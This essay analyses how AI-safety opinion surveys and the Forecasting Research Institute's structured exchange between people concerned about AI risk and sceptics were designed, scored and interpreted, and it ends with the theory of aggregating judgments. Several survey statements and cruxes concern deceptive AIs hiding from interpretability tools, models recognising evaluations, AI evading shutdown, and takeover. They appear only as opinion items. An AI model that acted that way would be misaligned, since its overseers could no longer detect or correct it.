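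| Statement | Forum voters | Panel mean | Panel standard deviation | Panel standard error | Rough 95% range for panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools | 84% agreed | +0.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −1.1 to +1.9 |
| Marginal work on AI s-risks matters more than marginal work on x-risks | mean −1.2 | +1.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 to +3.0 |

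The standard error estimates how far a sample's average typically differs from the average of the larger group it came from. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which gives $2.6/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.7$ for the first statement and $3.2/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.9$ for the second. Both ranges in the table include zero, so even if the panel were a random sample of alignment researchers, it would not show which way researchers lean on either statement.

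The gap between the two groups on s-risk is better supported. Their averages are 2.4 points apart, nearly three times the panel's standard error, and the forum's average is more precise because many more people voted there. However, CaML singled out this statement because it had the biggest gap, and the biggest of many noisy gaps is usually larger than the true difference.

The gap on interpretability may be smaller than it looks, because the table compares a percentage with an average. If ten panellists had voted +2, two had voted −3 and two had voted −4, the mean would be +0.4 and the standard deviation 2.6, as CaML reported, yet 71% of the panel would have agreed. Agreement of 84% would have meant about 12 people instead of ten. CaML plotted the individual answers and described the panel as more evenly split than the forum, but the summary figures alone would also fit a panel that mostly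 agreed with the forum, with a few firm dissenters.

A survey of 14 people is enough to show that researchers disagree about a claim. If four well-informed researchers firmly reject it, nobody can fairly call it settled. But the sample is too small to show whether 40% or 70% of the field accepts the claim. When answers vary as widely as these, estimating the average to within about 0.6 points either way takes a random sample of around 100 people.

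Standard errors do not account for mistakes in choosing the panel. Howie Lempel counted about five panellists who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, one who focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more who was unusually concerned with suffering. Together they make up about half the panel, and Lempel doubted that anyone would say the same of core alignment researchers. CaML called the objection fair but said it helped to anchor the poll with people who had thought deeply about the subject. The EA Forum version of the report now says near the top that most of the panellists focus on s-risks, while the LessWrong version warns about the panel's makeup only in the caveats at the end.

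An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the seven suffering-focused panellists gave the s-risk statement an average of +3.5 and the other seven gave it −1.1. The panel's average would be +1.2, as CaML found. In a field where only one researcher in ten was suffering-focused, the same opinions would average about −0.6, which would put the panel on the same side as the forum.

The forum voters were not a random sample either, so results on which both groups leaned the same way deserve more trust. For example, only three of 73 forum voters agreed that s-risk research is on track, and the panel disagreed with the statement too. People could reject it whether or not they consider s-risks a priority. Some commenters blamed the lack of clear feedback, and one wrote that nobody in the field had any idea what they were doing.

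### How wording changed the answers

The panel and the public saw slightly different statements. CaML added clarifications after hearing from the panel, which helped the public but made the two groups harder to compare. It made at least one more change during the public vote. When someone complained that "deceptive AIs" was imprecise, CaML agreed to add that it meant AIs trying to hide features of themselves from humans and operators.

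The rest of that statement was also open to different readings. One voter took it to mean only that hiding from interpretability tools was possible, and thought this was overwhelmingly likely to happen at least once. CaML replied that people should fully disagree only if they were confident that interpretability would basically solve deception detection. A panellist addressed a stronger claim, writing that deceptive AIs would evade the tools only under strong training pressure or with a lot of control over training. The 84% figure therefore probably includes both people who think interpretability is nearly hopeless and people who think it will sometimes fail.

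The word "neglected" caused a similar problem in the statement on non-human suffering, which had split forum voters into two camps. According to CaML, those who agreed were more likely to be comparing the attention such suffering gets with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed were comparing it with the attention most people would give it. Someone could hold both opinions, so the two camps may disagree much less about the facts than their votes suggest.

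Some statements combined a prediction with a cause. One was that benchmarks will become useless because of "eval awareness", a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. One voter expected benchmarks to become pretty useless for other reasons, such as no longer reflecting real-world use, but could not accept the prediction and reject the cause. Splitting the statement in two would have fixed this but added one more question.

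Footnotes did not prevent every misunderstanding. CaML explained in a footnote that the s-risk statement was about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. Several voters still responded by arguing about whether extinction or extreme suffering would be worse. Another person thought a statement about the risks of "values alignment" compared aligned AI with unaligned AI, until they saw the organisers' explanation in the comments. CaML had used the term to mean giving an AI specific values, as opposed to properties like corrigibility. Another voter reported changing one answer considerably after reading such a comment. So discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it also exposes voters to other people's opinions before they vote.

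CaML accepted much of this criticism. One organiser promised to think about how specific future statements should be, but expected a trade-off between clarity and accessibility. The organisers also defended some of the vagueness as deliberate. For example, they left "consciousness" undefined because they were asking about all the research topics usually grouped under that name. This is reasonable for deciding where to send money, but works less well for finding out what people believe about consciousness.

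Votes near the middle of the scale were already hard to interpret because they mixed neutral voters with ignorant ones, and the instructions may have made them harder. CaML told voters that their "% agree" should be their credence, or how likely they thought the statement was to be true. But the forum displays votes on either side of a midpoint, as "20% disagree" or "20% agree". Someone who thinks a statement has a 20% chance of being true could follow the instruction literally, vote "20% agree" and count as a supporter. Someone else with the same belief could choose the point a fifth of the way along the line, which is −3 on CaML's scale, and count as a clear opponent.

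Precise probabilities don't remove every problem either. In a comment on LessWrong's 2023 *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, one user put the chance that effective altruism had done more harm than good at about 52%, with wide error bars. This user would vote the same way as someone certain of the harm on a claim that the chance is above 50%. The user suggested a threshold of 60% instead, which would at least separate people with a definite opinion from those who are almost undecided.

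Some of the claims in that poll were about a change from the present. For instance, one said that worried researchers should prioritise working at large AI companies "marginally more than they currently do". This is more precise than asking whether such work is good, but voters have to know what researchers currently do. A voter in CaML's poll had the same trouble with a statement that one line of research is "underrated", and admitted having little idea how the community rated it.

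### General statements and the "I don't know" option

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) handled the midpoint better in its survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by letting respondents answer "I don't know" instead of choosing a rating. It invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

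The extra "don't know" option separated respondents who had no answer from those who were neutral. On whether companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models, 28.9% of those who answered neither agreed nor disagreed and 15.8% didn't know. On CaML's scale, which lacked the option, nearly 45% might have chosen the midpoint. On whether companies should adopt an "enterprise risk management" framework, a standard way of managing risks across a whole organisation, 25.5% didn't know. GovAI concluded that many respondents didn't know what the term meant and that it should have explained the term better. Without the option, these respondents might have been counted as experts with neutral views.

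In GovAI's survey, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and only 4.6% disagreed. For seven of the practices, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and hiring outsiders to audit them, 98% agreed. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but they considered the high agreement useful as a base for developing detailed standards.

The results support their suspicion. The statement that companies should establish "appropriate safety restrictions" averaged 1.8. Specific restrictions had less support, such as releasing models in stages (1.3) or offering them only through an interface that the company controls (1.2), even though the statement about interfaces was only that companies should "strongly consider" this. Each respondent could take "appropriate" to mean the restrictions they would choose themselves. Similarly, the statement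 that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities averaged 1.6, and people could agree with it whether they would stop at the first warning sign or almost never.

Broad principles are a sensible start for a government looking for common ground, but they are much less useful for finding out where researchers disagree, because the statements leave out the thresholds and details in dispute. GovAI also didn't specify a date, and acknowledged that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of the years just before AGI.

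Support for a practice also differs from the priority people give it. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' *New Survey* lists Rohin Shah among the participants who agreed to be named. In the 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah argued that the safety community puts too much emphasis on testing models before each release. The survey answers were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how Shah voted in 2023. But someone could, without contradiction, agree that companies should run such tests and think that campaigners ask for them too often. The DeepMind team had the same problem with arguments about risk.

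### Predicting what colleagues believe

CaML suspected that alignment researchers misjudge one another's opinions, and a survey from the spring of 2024 had already found signs of this. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported answers from about 125 alignment researchers, whom their company, AE Studio, had recruited mostly through LessWrong. Respondents first rated statements of the form "I think X" and later rated ones of the form "I think the community believes X".

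Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that other researchers did. They also predicted that the community would see progress in AI capabilities and progress in alignment as incompatible, though their own answers leaned fairly strongly the other way. They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected others to be. However, they accurately predicted how promising their colleagues found different research directions, with interpretability and evaluations favoured over theoretical work.

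One possible reason is that anyone can see which papers people write and which groups are hiring, but private expectations about AGI are harder to observe, and people with alarming views may talk about them more. If so, voting on single claims would add the most information about beliefs that nobody can infer from behaviour, and less about which research is popular. Voters could probably also judge whether a research direction is "underrated" more easily than whether a belief is.

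The mismatch may also have arisen because respondents described the community correctly but differed from it themselves. In the comments on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone who had abandoned the questionnaire because it was too long expected those who finished it to be more junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and many other organisations.

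This reply shows that the sample was not made up of hobbyists, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The list of organisations includes any with even one respondent. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner than junior ones, respondents' predictions could have been right about the people they had in mind.

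The scale also adds some noise. A person who somewhat agrees that "the community believes X" may mean that the community believes it mildly, or that a small majority believes it strongly. AE Studio suggested a better tool that lets people predict the whole spread of answers. Asking "What percentage of respondents will agree?" would be simpler and remove most of the ambiguity.

### Which agreements recur

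These surveys worded their questions differently, so we can compare only similar claims, not identical ones. Support for interpretability and evaluations recurs across the surveys. AE Studio's respondents rated them the most promising areas of research. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them most excited about mechanistic interpretability, evaluations that test a model from the outside, and governance research. DeepMind's team listed more interpretability work among the possible implications of its survey, and almost all of GovAI's experts wanted tests for dangerous capabilities.

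People can favor interpretability research without being confident that it will succeed. Most of CaML's forum voters thought deceptive AIs would be able to hide from interpretability tools. AE Studio's respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, although they liked interpretability better than the alternatives. In a poll that asked only whether interpretability is "promising", people who expect it to work could therefore vote the same way as people who merely expect everything else to do worse.

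Researchers also repeatedly treat takeover by a misaligned AI as a serious possibility. The DeepMind team largely accepted that an AI with sufficiently high capabilities could take over, though one member remarked that the claim depended heavily on the phrase "sufficiently high". In McLean's interviews, seven people accepted the usual takeover story to some degree and two explicitly disagreed with it. The other eight can't be counted on either side, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. The seven are 41% of all interviewees but 78% of those with a recorded opinion. Asking everyone about the same claim would have avoided this problem.

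Part of this agreement comes from who was interviewed. McLean noted that everyone invited already took AI at least somewhat seriously as an existential risk. At the pessimistic end, nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, was available for an interview, though many interviewees criticised it. Leaving out both sceptics and the most pessimistic researchers would make almost any field look more united. Even so, McLean found the experts more divided on many important questions than an outsider might expect.

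Support for a pause depends heavily on the wording. More than 60% of AE Studio's alignment researchers supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", which combines two policies, so someone who wants slower progress but opposes a halt would agree. Some of McLean's interviewees listed advocacy for a pause among the safety movement's mistakes. A 2025 survey by Field, described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), offered more choices. Participants could say that humanity should never build AGI, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful systems as fast as possible. A supporter of a dramatic slowdown could reasonably choose any of the first three.

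The ranking of s-risks against x-risks changes with the sample, as CaML's two groups show. Respondents to GovAI's survey were nearly unanimous, but they would probably agree less if the statements included thresholds and dates. AE Studio's finding on timelines dates from spring 2024, and opinions about when AGI will arrive can change within months.

Even when several surveys find the same agreement, their results are not fully independent. The field is small, and both AE Studio and CaML found respondents through the same forums. Cameron Berg, who co-wrote AE Studio's report, was also one of CaML's 14 panellists. Some people have probably answered several of these surveys, so the same result in three surveys is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate groups of researchers.

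## A structured exchange between people who disagree about AI risk

Surveys of single claims can show which claims researchers dispute, but not whether finding those claims explains or reduces the disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, tested this by paying 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for their cruxes together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

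According to Hadshar, the project grew out of a 2022 FRI tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's estimates. Critics objected that the two sides had barely engaged with each other and that the best advocates for AI risk were missing, so FRI designed the second project to address those objections.

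### How the exchange worked

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, and also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

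The participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Together with FRI, they produced about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that would be resolved by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question. They then spent about an hour on each of four questions, including more careful versions of some of the 33.

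These questions were all meant to help answer the larger question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

### How to score a crux

For each crux, participants gave the probability of a catastrophe, the probability that the crux would come true, and the probability of a catastrophe if it did. The last of these is a conditional forecast. In one of FRI's examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does she will raise her 20% to 28%. To be consistent, she must then lower it to about 15.7% if it doesn't:

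$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% \approx 20\%$$

FRI calculated the "if it doesn't" forecasts in this way instead of asking for them.

Value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If $C$ is the crux and $U$ is the catastrophe, it is

$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U|\neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

where $D(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is a measure of how far a new forecast $q$ is from an old forecast $p$. FRI used logarithms because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

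Alice's crux has 2.1% of the value of a perfect question, which would tell her outright whether the catastrophe happens. The figure is this low because modest changes of mind count for little on the logarithmic scale. Alice expects her crux to shift her probability by 5.6 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for a perfect question, so by that measure it does about 17% as well.

Value of discrimination measures how much closer together two people expect the answer to bring them. It is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement once they know the answer:

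$$\mathrm{VOD} = J_{\text{now}} - \big[\,p\,J_{\text{yes}} + (1-p)\,J_{\text{no}}\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the sum of the distances $D$ between the two forecasts, measured in each direction, and $p$ is the geometric mean of the two people's odds for the crux, converted back to a probability. A negative value means they expect to end up further apart.

A perfect crux is possible in principle. FRI imagines two people who put the risk at 1% and 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't, but one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

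### How far the forecasts moved

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, nearly all of it on the concerned side, but the debate explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they had been impressed by how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something that could have come out of the exchange, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

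In a survey at the end, each camp summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the lack of movement. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Karger, one of the study's leaders, said in 80,000 Hours' interview *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement, which is fair, although nobody has tried it.

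### What the best crux would settle

One of the strongest cruxes was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. FRI calculated the value of discrimination for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake and Yael (both aliases):

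| | Chance of METR finding | Catastrophe now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

If METR does find these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will widen from 22.7 points to about 30, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it doesn't, the gap will narrow to 19.2 points. FRI's formula gives an expected reduction of 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

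Even this small gain depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but falls to about 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Resolving the crux brings the two closer mainly if the feared abilities don't appear and Yael becomes less worried.

The camps were far apart on the METR question, with a median of 1% among sceptics and 25% among the concerned. But agreeing on it would leave nearly all of their disagreement about catastrophe in place, because they disagree mostly about what follows from the claim. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if the finding came and 0.1% if it didn't, so a sceptic with those numbers who was persuaded to accept the concerned group's 25% would end up at about 0.3%. A vote on the claim alone would wrongly make it look like the main point of dispute.

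The widest disagreement on any crux was over whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance and the median sceptic 10%, yet the median person in both camps said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. Both camps gave a 5% chance to an in-principle solution to the alignment problem by 2030, but such a solution would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. A poll would have shown strong disagreement about testing and agreement about alignment, and both results would have been as misleading as some of the DeepMind team's single ratings.

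Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would signal higher or lower risk. One such event was the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought this would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Some took such growth as evidence that people can control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI is on its way. The concerned group was split six to five.

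### Each camp waits for its own side

The two camps' most informative questions were quite different. This table gives the median value of information for some of them, as a percentage of what a perfect question would provide:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five prominent alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
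| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could cause human extinction | 0.45% | 0% |

Each camp's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics were not much interested in alignment researchers' opinions. One, under the alias Gus, wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their view might be no reason for Gus to change too. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about whether the researchers would halve their estimates would ignore the result. FRI expected the result to push the camps further apart, because the researchers most likely won't halve their estimates, which would make the concerned more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

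An event with a low score may still be important to someone. The METR finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but it scored low because sceptics thought it very unlikely, as Karger explained to 80,000 Hours. FRI calls events like this red flags and lists them separately. They may be more useful than the official cruxes for mapping agreement, because they show that the two camps fear some of the same things.

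### Closer over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. The medians were:

| At least one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
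| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole period. Both camps also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics.

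A good part of the dispute is about timing. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption of new technology. The two camps might vote alike on "AI will probably never do terrible harm", but adding a date to the statement would show their disagreement.

How much closer the camps are depends on whether their forecasts are compared by ratio or by difference. Widening the set of harms while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio from well over 100 to about five, but increases the difference from about 20 percentage points to 27. The difference falls to ten points only when the deadline is also extended by 900 years. Nobody has shown that people can forecast that far ahead, and many participants made the same point about their own forecasts.

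### Why so little of the gap closed

Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement comes partly from a difference in worldview. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly. They argued that many things must go wrong before everyone dies. The concerned group replied that people can survive alongside something much smarter only if many things go right. If each argument involves four independent events, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' argument gives a 6% chance of disaster and the concerned group's gives 94%.

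This fits what participants wrote, but the study didn't measure worldviews, so the worldview label partly stands for whatever the cruxes failed to explain. One EA Forum reader objected that the concerned participants might rely on long arguments only when the subject is AI. Another suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to offer a theory, while the other side can point to history. FRI would like to test this by seeing whether the same people reason differently about other subjects. The 2022 tournament gives a hint, since experts there gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other extinction risks too, though the difference was much larger for AI.

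The cruxes may simply have been poor. Both camps thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their final goals, yet a question about four peer-reviewed examples of this was worthless to the median person in each camp. One participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce. The METR question is also ambiguous, since "evading deactivation" could mean renting servers from several companies or breaking into guarded data centres. Extra thought also changed the answers. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk estimate rose to 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. When the group spent an hour on nearly the same question, the disasters slightly lowered its median estimate, to 17%.

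People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several then lowered them because policymakers had started to pay attention. The gap between the camps' medians narrowed more in those two months than FRI expects the best crux to narrow it by 2030. The 5% figure is therefore uncertain, and the real effect of a METR finding could be several times larger.

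Still, better questions would probably not have included a decisive one. FRI argues that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. This isn't a proof, as FRI's own example of explosive growth shows. But for one question to settle a disagreement, two people must agree on how likely the catastrophe would be given each answer, and their forecasts of the answer must differ by at least as many percentage points as their forecasts of the catastrophe. The camps rarely agreed on what an answer would mean. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters also often made similar short-term forecasts and still disagreed about extinction.

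Several cruxes together might change a forecast more than any single one, but FRI asked about them one at a time, which leaves a gap in the study. Take a sceptic who thinks that catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with a 10% chance, for a total risk of 0.01%. Learning that one step has happened raises the risk to only 0.1%, but learning that three have happened raises it to 10%. Cruxes can also overlap. FRI notes that if METR finds power-seeking AI, it is also more likely that AI writes and releases better AI unasked, so the second piece of news would add less. Ten yes-or-no cruxes have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to ask about. FRI's Conditional Trees project addresses this by using AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities, with the most informative questions at the branches.

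The importance of peers suggests another explanation, that people hold the views of their group. Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards a more innocent reading. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen new evidence, and it would probably convince you too. The forecasts fit both readings equally well. One could test between them by telling participants exactly what evidence had changed their peers' minds and checking whether the peers' opinion still made a difference. The distinction matters less for counting votes, because either way the votes of researchers who trust the same few people will not be independent.

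### One question that AI has answered

Most of the questions run until 2030, but events seem to have settled one early. FRI asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's open problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). Under FRI's rules, a panel from Open Philanthropy decides whether AI supplied the key pieces.

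The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group had, with medians of 20% and 10%. Neither group expected even such a famous mathematical result to change the dispute much. If it happened, the sceptics' median risk would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% instead of about 24%. It would be well worth asking the same 22 people again, to test whether conditional forecasts predict real changes of mind.

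### From forecasters to alignment researchers

Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, so the results apply only partly to disputes among alignment researchers. Two alignment researchers who disagree usually know the same literature and take long theoretical arguments seriously, and they are more likely to respect the same experts. So their worldviews are less likely to differ as deeply as those of FRI's camps, and they can find a shared crux more easily.

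The concerned group is the better guide. Its members disagreed widely at the start, with forecasts from 4% to 65%. On nine questions they all agreed on whether a "yes" would raise or lower their forecasts, while the sceptics were much more mixed. But the concerned group was divided on the METR question. Some thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer, some thought it would mean that testing was working well, and one couldn't say how these would balance out. A vote on whether METR will report such abilities wouldn't reveal any of this.

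The Forecasting Research Institute has not reported which cruxes best divide the concerned participants from one another, but anyone can work this out from its *adversarial-collab* data package, which contains the three probabilities each participant gave for each question. With only 11 people, the answer would be rough. The same three probabilities from 100 alignment researchers would show much more than their votes on the claims, and would take each researcher only a few minutes per question.

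## The theory of combining judgments on linked claims

Suppose 100 alignment researchers have answered a question about every claim in an argument. The obvious way to summarize what the field believes, which is to combine the majority answers on each claim, can produce a contradiction even if every researcher reasons perfectly.

### Majorities made up of different people

Three hypothetical researchers are discussing whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. They agree that it will if, and only if, two premises are true: the AI would pursue harmful goals, and people would fail to correct it.

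| | Harmful goals? | Correction fails? | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
| Omar | yes | no | no |
| Ruth | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Omar expects AI systems to have harmful goals but trusts people to correct them. Ruth thinks people would fail to correct a harmful AI but doubts that anyone will build one. Two of the three accept each premise, but two reject the conclusion. The three judges in the contract case split the same way, and legal scholars call this pattern the doctrinal paradox. It differs from Ostrogorski's paradox, where each voter picks the side they agree with on more issues, because here the conclusion follows logically from the premises.

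With three or more premises, a majority can accept each premise even if nobody accepts the conclusion. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise wins by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the purchase. Similarly, if ten people each rejected a different one of ten premises, every premise would have 90% support and nobody would accept a conclusion that required all ten.

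The paradox can also occur in reverse. When a conclusion needs only one of its premises to be true, a majority can reject each premise but accept the conclusion. Suppose one researcher expects a catastrophe from the misuse of AI, another expects one from loss of control, and a third expects neither. In a poll on each danger, two-thirds would say they don't expect it to cause a catastrophe, yet two-thirds expect a catastrophe from one or the other.

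The size of this problem depends on how much the majorities overlap. If a share $s_1$ of voters accepts one premise and a share $s_2$ accepts another, then at least $s_1 + s_2 - 1$ of them accept both. If two premises have 80% support each, at least 60% of voters accept both, and the paradox can't arise. If they have two-thirds support each, as few as one-third of voters may accept both. With six equally popular premises, each needs about 92% support to guarantee that a majority accepts all six. These are worst cases, and anyone who has the individual ballots can count the voters who accept every premise.

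### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that neither majority voting nor any other rule can avoid the paradox while meeting a few conditions that most people would want. Their theorem covers yes-or-no judgments by two or more people on at least two separate claims, the statement that both are true, and the statement that they are not both true.

Each voter's judgments must satisfy three requirements. They must be complete, so the voter takes a side on every claim. They must be consistent, so the voter never accepts both a claim and its denial. They must also be deductively closed, which means that the voter accepts whatever follows from the claims they accept. The group's judgments must satisfy the same requirements, and the rule that produces them must meet three conditions:

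- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of opinions that rational voters could hold.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who casts which vote.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and the same standard applies to every claim.

No rule can do all of this, as the case of Ines, Omar and Ruth shows. Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a claim can depend only on how many people support it. "Harmful goals", "correction fails" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "both", which implies the two premises it did not accept. Adding voters in opposing pairs extends the argument to any larger odd number, and with an even number a tie leads to the same impossibility.

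The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so requiring two-thirds support or unanimity doesn't avoid the result. At least one of the proof's assumptions has to be relaxed, and List and Pettit go through the options.

The first is to drop universal domain, which does no harm if the voters' opinions fit a suitable pattern. One such pattern is that the voters can be lined up so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. List and Pettit call this unidimensional alignment. With an odd number of voters, the majority then agrees with the middle voter on every claim, so its judgments are consistent because that voter's are. Ines, Omar and Ruth can't be lined up this way. Alignment researchers could be if their opinions on every claim reflected a single scale from optimism to pessimism, but the evidence is against this. Even the concerned participants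 in the Forecasting Research Institute's exchange disagreed about whether a finding of dangerous abilities would be good or bad news.

Some theorists of democracy hope that discussion will arrange people's opinions along a line in this way. People would see the dispute in the same terms, even if they still disagreed about where on the line to stand. Nobody has checked the individual answers in any of the alignment surveys for this pattern, although anyone with the ballots could do so in an afternoon.

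Dropping anonymity means giving someone the authority to settle conflicts, as company directors often do. Weighting votes unequally, as LessWrong does, is not enough unless one of the three researchers has a vote that counts for at least as much as the other two combined. With milder weighting, any two researchers can outvote the third, so the paradox remains.

A group can also give up completeness and take no position on claims that lack overwhelming support. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, give the exact threshold. Suppose $n$ people vote, and the largest set of claims that is inconsistent as a whole, but consistent once any one claim is removed, has $z$ members. The group stays consistent if it accepts only claims with more than $n - n/z$ votes. For an argument with six premises, that set consists of the premises and the denial of the conclusion, so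 $z$ is 7 and a group of 100 would need 86 votes. The 84% of CaML's forum voters who expected deceptive AIs to be able to hide from interpretability tools would fall just short. A group that followed this rule would rarely take a position on a contested question.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to drop systematicity and treat some claims differently from others. Under the premise-based procedure, people vote only on the premises, and the conclusion follows by logic. For the three researchers, this gives a verdict of catastrophe, which two of them reject. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the conclusion, so the verdict is no catastrophe and the group takes no position on the premises.

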